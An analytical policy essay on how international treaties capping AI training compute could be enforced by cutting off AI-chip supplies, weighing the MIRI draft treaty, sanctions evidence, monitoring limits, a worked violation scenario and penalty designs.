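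*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

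Under the MIRI draft, if the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring or "relinquishment of AI hardware", "call for sanctions", or recommend "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft does not name a chip cutoff as a penalty for members. But a technical body would have to authorize every sale of AI chips. It would normally approve sales to members but not to outsiders, and it could presumably refuse further deliveries to a violator.

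Both proposals use chips mainly as a reward for joining, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade in CFCs. Under *Chips for Peace*, a violator would be expelled and lose that reward. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

The newest work deals more with catching violators than with punishing them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, but leaves out the choice of penalties. Seven of the proposals would use on-site inspectors, but only three include export controls on AI chips, and only the MIRI draft provides for restricting outsiders' access to cloud computing.

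### How the evidence bears on such a threat

Morgan and Kobayashi estimate that about 11 percent of sanctions threats succeed in security disputes, though the estimate is shaky. A threat to cut off chips would differ from the typical case in that estimate in several ways, some of which should raise its odds of success and others lower them.

The target's potential loss should raise the odds that a threat to withhold chips works, because expected cost is the best-supported predictor of success and most countries could not replace Nvidia's chips. Even China would struggle to replace them, since Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The institute attributes much of the gap to export controls and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as its American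 competition. The House Select Committee, a congressional panel on China, also describes Chinese developers as dependent on foreign cloud computing.

These sources support the controls and have reason to present China as far behind. Bessent also acknowledged in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so Beijing already accepts part of the loss voluntarily. This factor therefore strongly favours the threat against a country without its own chip industry, but only moderately against China.

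Clear threats work somewhat better than vague ones, and a computing limit can be a plain number. But the number could not stay fixed for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a developer could stay within a limit of 10^24 calculations and train a model as capable as one that needed 27 times as much computing when the treaty began. Their draft treaty would ban most research on better algorithms and let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. A government could then breach a limit that did not exist when its developers started work.

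Proof is a harder problem. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings that housed only 15 percent. (It looked only for large facilities.)

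How much doubtful proof weakens the threat depends on what the agreement limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 calculations. If larger groups of chips worked as efficiently, 10,000 of them would need little more than a day. A cap on the total number of chips a country runs would be easier to police, because a violation large enough to matter would probably require large buildings and a lot of electricity. Clarity therefore helps the threat a little, while doubtful proof hurts it a lot if the agreement limits training runs and less if it limits installed chips.

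The cost to the sender depends on the target. Cutting off a small country during a chip shortage would cost suppliers almost nothing, but China could retaliate against companies that have nothing to do with AI agreements. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue in China than in the United States, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Cost is therefore a reason to expect a threat to work better against a small country than against China, although the statistical evidence that cost matters is thin.

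America's reputation makes a threat to withhold chips less credible. When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, read the decision as an implicit admission that China's pressure had worked. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes a pattern of American concessions that Beijing answers with toughness. Other countries have also seen American policy change. In early 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world into three groups with different access to advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration had signalled it would repeal the rule before it took effect, and the administration did so days before the deadline.

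A penalty clause might avoid some of this damage, because a cutoff under a treaty would respond to a specific violation and other governments would have approved it in advance. But research on American backdowns suggests that China would still take the threat less seriously. Reputation probably has a moderate effect for China and a smaller one for states that Washington can more easily refuse.

The largest obstacle in China's case may be that it would have time to adapt. Export controls are the most fully implemented way of enforcing limits through hardware, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they would lose leverage if chip production spread to more suppliers. O'Keefe concedes that his scheme would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted" if China built an independent chip industry. A treaty would announce the penalty years before anyone used it,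 giving every member with the means a reason to build its own chip factories.

The MIRI draft tries to prevent this. It would restrict research on making AI chips and require the Executive Council's consensus for any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members. By signing, China would give up its best protection against the penalty. A country with no prospect of making advanced chips would have to adapt by smuggling or renting them, and the threat would keep most of its force for years.

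### Would the other suppliers agree?

The United States could start a cutoff alone by using its claimed authority over foreign-made chips. But it would need other governments to police their own traders and to withhold chipmaking machines that contain little American technology.

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands broadly shared its concerns but took most of a year to follow. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September, and China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023. A treaty could shorten the delay if each supplier country passed the necessary law before joining, so that a finding of violation led directly to refused export licences.

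Each government would still have its own reasons to hesitate. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would lose a large share of their sales, and the Netherlands has backed down once under Chinese pressure, in the Nexperia dispute. Samsung and SK Hynix make many of their memory chips in Chinese factories, which Beijing could easily target. These worries would matter much less if the violator were a small country.

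Taiwan's position is the most delicate. Beijing claims the island and would probably oppose letting it sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan admits inspectors under that treaty through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. But cutting off chips to a neighbour that threatens to invade is more dangerous than admitting inspectors. Taiwan depends on Washington for weapons and would find it hard to refuse an American request. However, ChinaFile notes that Trump has halted arms sales to Taiwan, so Taipei could reasonably worry that he would later settle with Beijing at its expense.

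Governments readily join arrangements that promise access to technology. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Joining is weak evidence that members would give up sales to punish a large customer. An institution that gave suppliers a vote might help, because institutional backing reduces the risk of retaliation and governments are more likely to carry out decisions they helped make. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members for a similar reason. The need for consent is a minor obstacle to punishing a small state but a serious one to punishing China, though this judgment rests on only a few episodes.

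### One violation over three years

Suppose an agreement lets each member run AI chips equivalent to up to 500,000 H100s. A large country that imports nearly all its chips has declared 480,000. Satellite images and electricity records suggest it is running another 150,000 at three sites it describes as ordinary data centres. Those chips would need about 150 megawatts in total, so the evidence is fairly good.

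Under the MIRI draft, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then ordered an inspection, the government would have 24 hours to open the sites. Suppose it refuses, citing military secrets, and the suppliers announce that they will stop deliveries in a month unless it shuts down the extra chips.

The table gives invented values for the country's choice. The country expects the extra computing power to be worth 3 a year for five years. Its loss from a cutoff would be 3 in the first year, while it used its stockpile and its existing chips kept running. The loss would rise to 6 in the second year, as the country fell behind others that were buying newer chips, and then decline to 5, 3 and 2 over the next three years as it found smugglers and domestic suppliers.

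| When the country decides | Cost of the cutoff still to come | Value of the extra chips still to come | Gain from conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, before deliveries stop | 19 | 15 | +4 |
| One year into the cutoff | 16 | 12 | +4 |
| Three years into the cutoff | 5 | 6 | −1 |

At one month, the country does better by conceding only if it puts the chance of a full five-year cutoff above 79 percent, assuming the alternative is no cutoff. If it expects the suppliers to give up after a year, it would lose 3 and gain 15 by holding out. The suppliers therefore have to persuade it that they will persist, which is hard for governments that have lifted earlier restrictions within months. They could commit themselves by passing the laws for the cutoff before the deadline. The country has reason to stall by offering to let inspectors into one of the three sites.

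After a year, the country knows the suppliers were serious and, unlike in many cutoffs, most of the harm is still to come. Meanwhile, the suppliers' own exporters are asking for exemptions, and dealers in third countries are reselling chips. The suppliers could tighten the cutoff by stopping cloud rentals and sales of chipmaking tools. They could also settle, for example by letting the country keep 70,000 of the extra chips, but every other member would learn that breaking the cap can raise it.

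By the third year, the country would no longer gain by conceding, and the cutoff would mostly serve to deny it chips. A change of government could still produce a settlement, as often happens in long disputes. Otherwise the suppliers would have to choose between an open-ended embargo, a deal that accepted some of the excess over the cap, and more forceful measures. If they did nothing more, members that had stayed under the cap would have less reason to keep doing so.

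The result would change if most of the value came early, because the country wanted the chips to train one powerful model. It might then gain 9 in the first year and only 6 afterwards. It would be eager to concede after a year, but by then it would have the model, so the suppliers would win the dispute without achieving the agreement's purpose.

The other change is to give the country a chip industry like China's. The cutoff might then cost it 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 over the five years, or 8 in total. The country would hold out even if it were certain the suppliers would never relent.

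### If the violator is the United States

To cut off the United States, foreign governments would have to stop factories from shipping American companies their own products. Taiwan could in principle order TSMC to hold back shipments, although TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, outside Taiwan's reach. South Korea could withhold memory, and the Netherlands and Japan could withhold chipmaking machines and spare parts.

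They would be very unlikely to do so, because all four governments rely on American military protection or weapons. Miller found that American threats restrained nuclear programmes mainly in states that depended on the United States, and here the states making the threat would depend on the country they were threatening. The United States could also hinder the investigation. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection in response to an accusation needs the consensus of the Executive Council, where the United States would have a seat. China would have to rely largely on its own intelligence services, which the draft allows it to use.

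China is the one government with both a reason to punish an American violation and the means to do so. It could withhold rare earths or gallium, and its restrictions on minerals helped bring about American concessions in 2025. An agreement could formally pair such a cutoff with an American chip cutoff. But a shortage of rare earths hurts carmakers before AI developers, and American investment in other sources would weaken the threat over time. Beijing might also hesitate to use up its strongest defence against tariffs and export controls in a dispute over AI.

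Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut the centres down. New chips could also have locks that disable them unless several governments keep renewing their approval. Either method would give China direct power over American AI computing. Each government would have to trust that the other would never use that power in a war, and that hackers would never take control of it. Scher and colleagues also think chip mechanisms secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

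If an American company broke the cap without official approval, the US government could fine it or shut down its data centres, so no foreign penalty would be needed. O'Keefe writes that his scheme would work best if private firms did most of the development and their governments regulated them in good faith. It would work badly if the government itself wanted the forbidden system. In that case, the most likely penalty is that China would stop observing the limits too. That threat could still deter Washington if it valued Chinese restraint, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

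### Choosing a penalty

An automatic trigger would start a cutoff once someone established a violation, without a new political decision. This would reduce doubts about suppliers' resolve, and their governments would not have to argue with exporters at that point. The main weakness is that it could punish an innocent state.

Suppose 40 states join and one of them cheats each year. The monitoring system catches a cheat 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuses 2 percent of the states that comply. In an average year it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 0.78 false ones, so if every alarm triggered an automatic cutoff, nearly half the cutoffs would hit states that had complied. Requiring two independent kinds of evidence, each with the same error rates, would reduce the false share to about 2 percent, but the cheat would escape about one time in five instead of one time in ten. Real sources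 of evidence are rarely fully independent, since a poor intelligence report can influence how analysts read a satellite image.

Tying the trigger to a refusal to admit inspectors would be safer, because a refusal is much easier to establish than a hidden violation. An innocent government could then avoid the penalty by opening the site, but doing so would reveal some of its secrets, which would give rivals a reason to make false accusations. The MIRI draft would limit this abuse by allowing at most 20 such inspections a year in any country and letting the inspected state help choose the team.

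A suspended penalty, like the denial order the United States held over ZTE, deters a state only to the extent that the state believes officials will activate it. A deposit would be more convincing, because a violator would already have given something up. Scher and colleagues suggest placing key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Few great powers would put their most important computers within reach of a foreign government, and the host would face heavy pressure from the owner. A smaller country that already rents much of its computing power abroad would give up less by doing so.

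Graduated cuts would let suppliers respond in proportion to a violation, which the Iran snapback did not allow, but they require a measurable quantity to reduce. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes limiting the total computing power that the United States sells to China, instead of trying to keep the chips a generation behind. This quota was not designed for a treaty but would suit one. The suppliers could reduce it by a tenth for a late declaration and by half for a refused inspection, and end deliveries for a hidden data centre.

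The risk is that the target learns from small cuts how to live with larger ones. Small cuts are also weak evidence of whether the suppliers would impose the full penalty. The quota would have to include rented chips, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access as an easy way around controls on physical exports.

Any of these designs would be stronger with a promise to restore supply, which would give the target a reason to give in. The MIRI draft would require a state that uses a Protective Action, such as a strike on a data centre, to publish the conditions for ending it. It has no such requirement for sanctions, but one could easily be added. The agreement could also require deliveries to resume once the technical body certifies that the violator has complied, which would make it harder for a supplier to add unrelated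 trade demands.

If a state could easily regain normal deliveries, it could cheat, use the extra chips for a year and then comply again. Suppliers could make this less attractive by taking back what the state gained. In the scenario, the country would have to surrender its 150,000 extra chips and then accept reduced deliveries for about as long as it had broken the cap. Suppliers would have to limit these penalties, because the harsher they were, the less reason the country would have to return to compliance.

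A penalty clause also encourages states to stockpile chips before they sign, and those stockpiles can be large. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calculated that US rules introduced in January 2026 would have let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, or the equivalent of nearly 900,000 with AMD's chips included. It put the total at 2.3 million if Washington approved every chip that the rules newly allowed.

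A cap on installed computing power removes some of the incentive to stockpile chips, because the chips a country declares count against its limit. The MIRI draft would give members 120 days after the agreement took effect to declare their larger groups of chips. It would count broken chips as working until the technical body certified their destruction, and it would let the council limit world production so that members could not build up a reserve. But negotiations could last years before the agreement took effect, and a government could hide some of the chips it bought during that time.

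The negotiators could discourage this by choosing an early reference date, such as the day talks began, and requiring each state to account for every chip delivered since. Nvidia, AMD and server makers know roughly what they shipped and to whom, so inspectors could compare their sales records with each declaration. Those records would not show where smuggled chips had gone or cover chips that a country made at home.
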